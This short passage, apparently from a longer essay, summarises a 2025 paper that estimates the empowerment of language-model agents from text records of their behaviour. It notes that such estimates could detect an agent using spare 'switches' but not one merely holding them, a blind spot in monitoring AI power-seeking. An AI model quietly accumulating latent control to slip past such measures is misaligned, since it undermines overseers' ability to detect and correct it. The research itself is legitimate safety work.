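*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, concerns the power of AI agents, not of people, so it tests neither C nor I. It estimates how strongly a language-model agent's actions affect what happens later, using only text records of its behaviour. According to Ellis and colleagues, the estimates correlated closely with how well agents performed tasks on the web. An estimate of this kind might reveal that an agent was using spare switches like those in the box example, but not that it was merely holding them.
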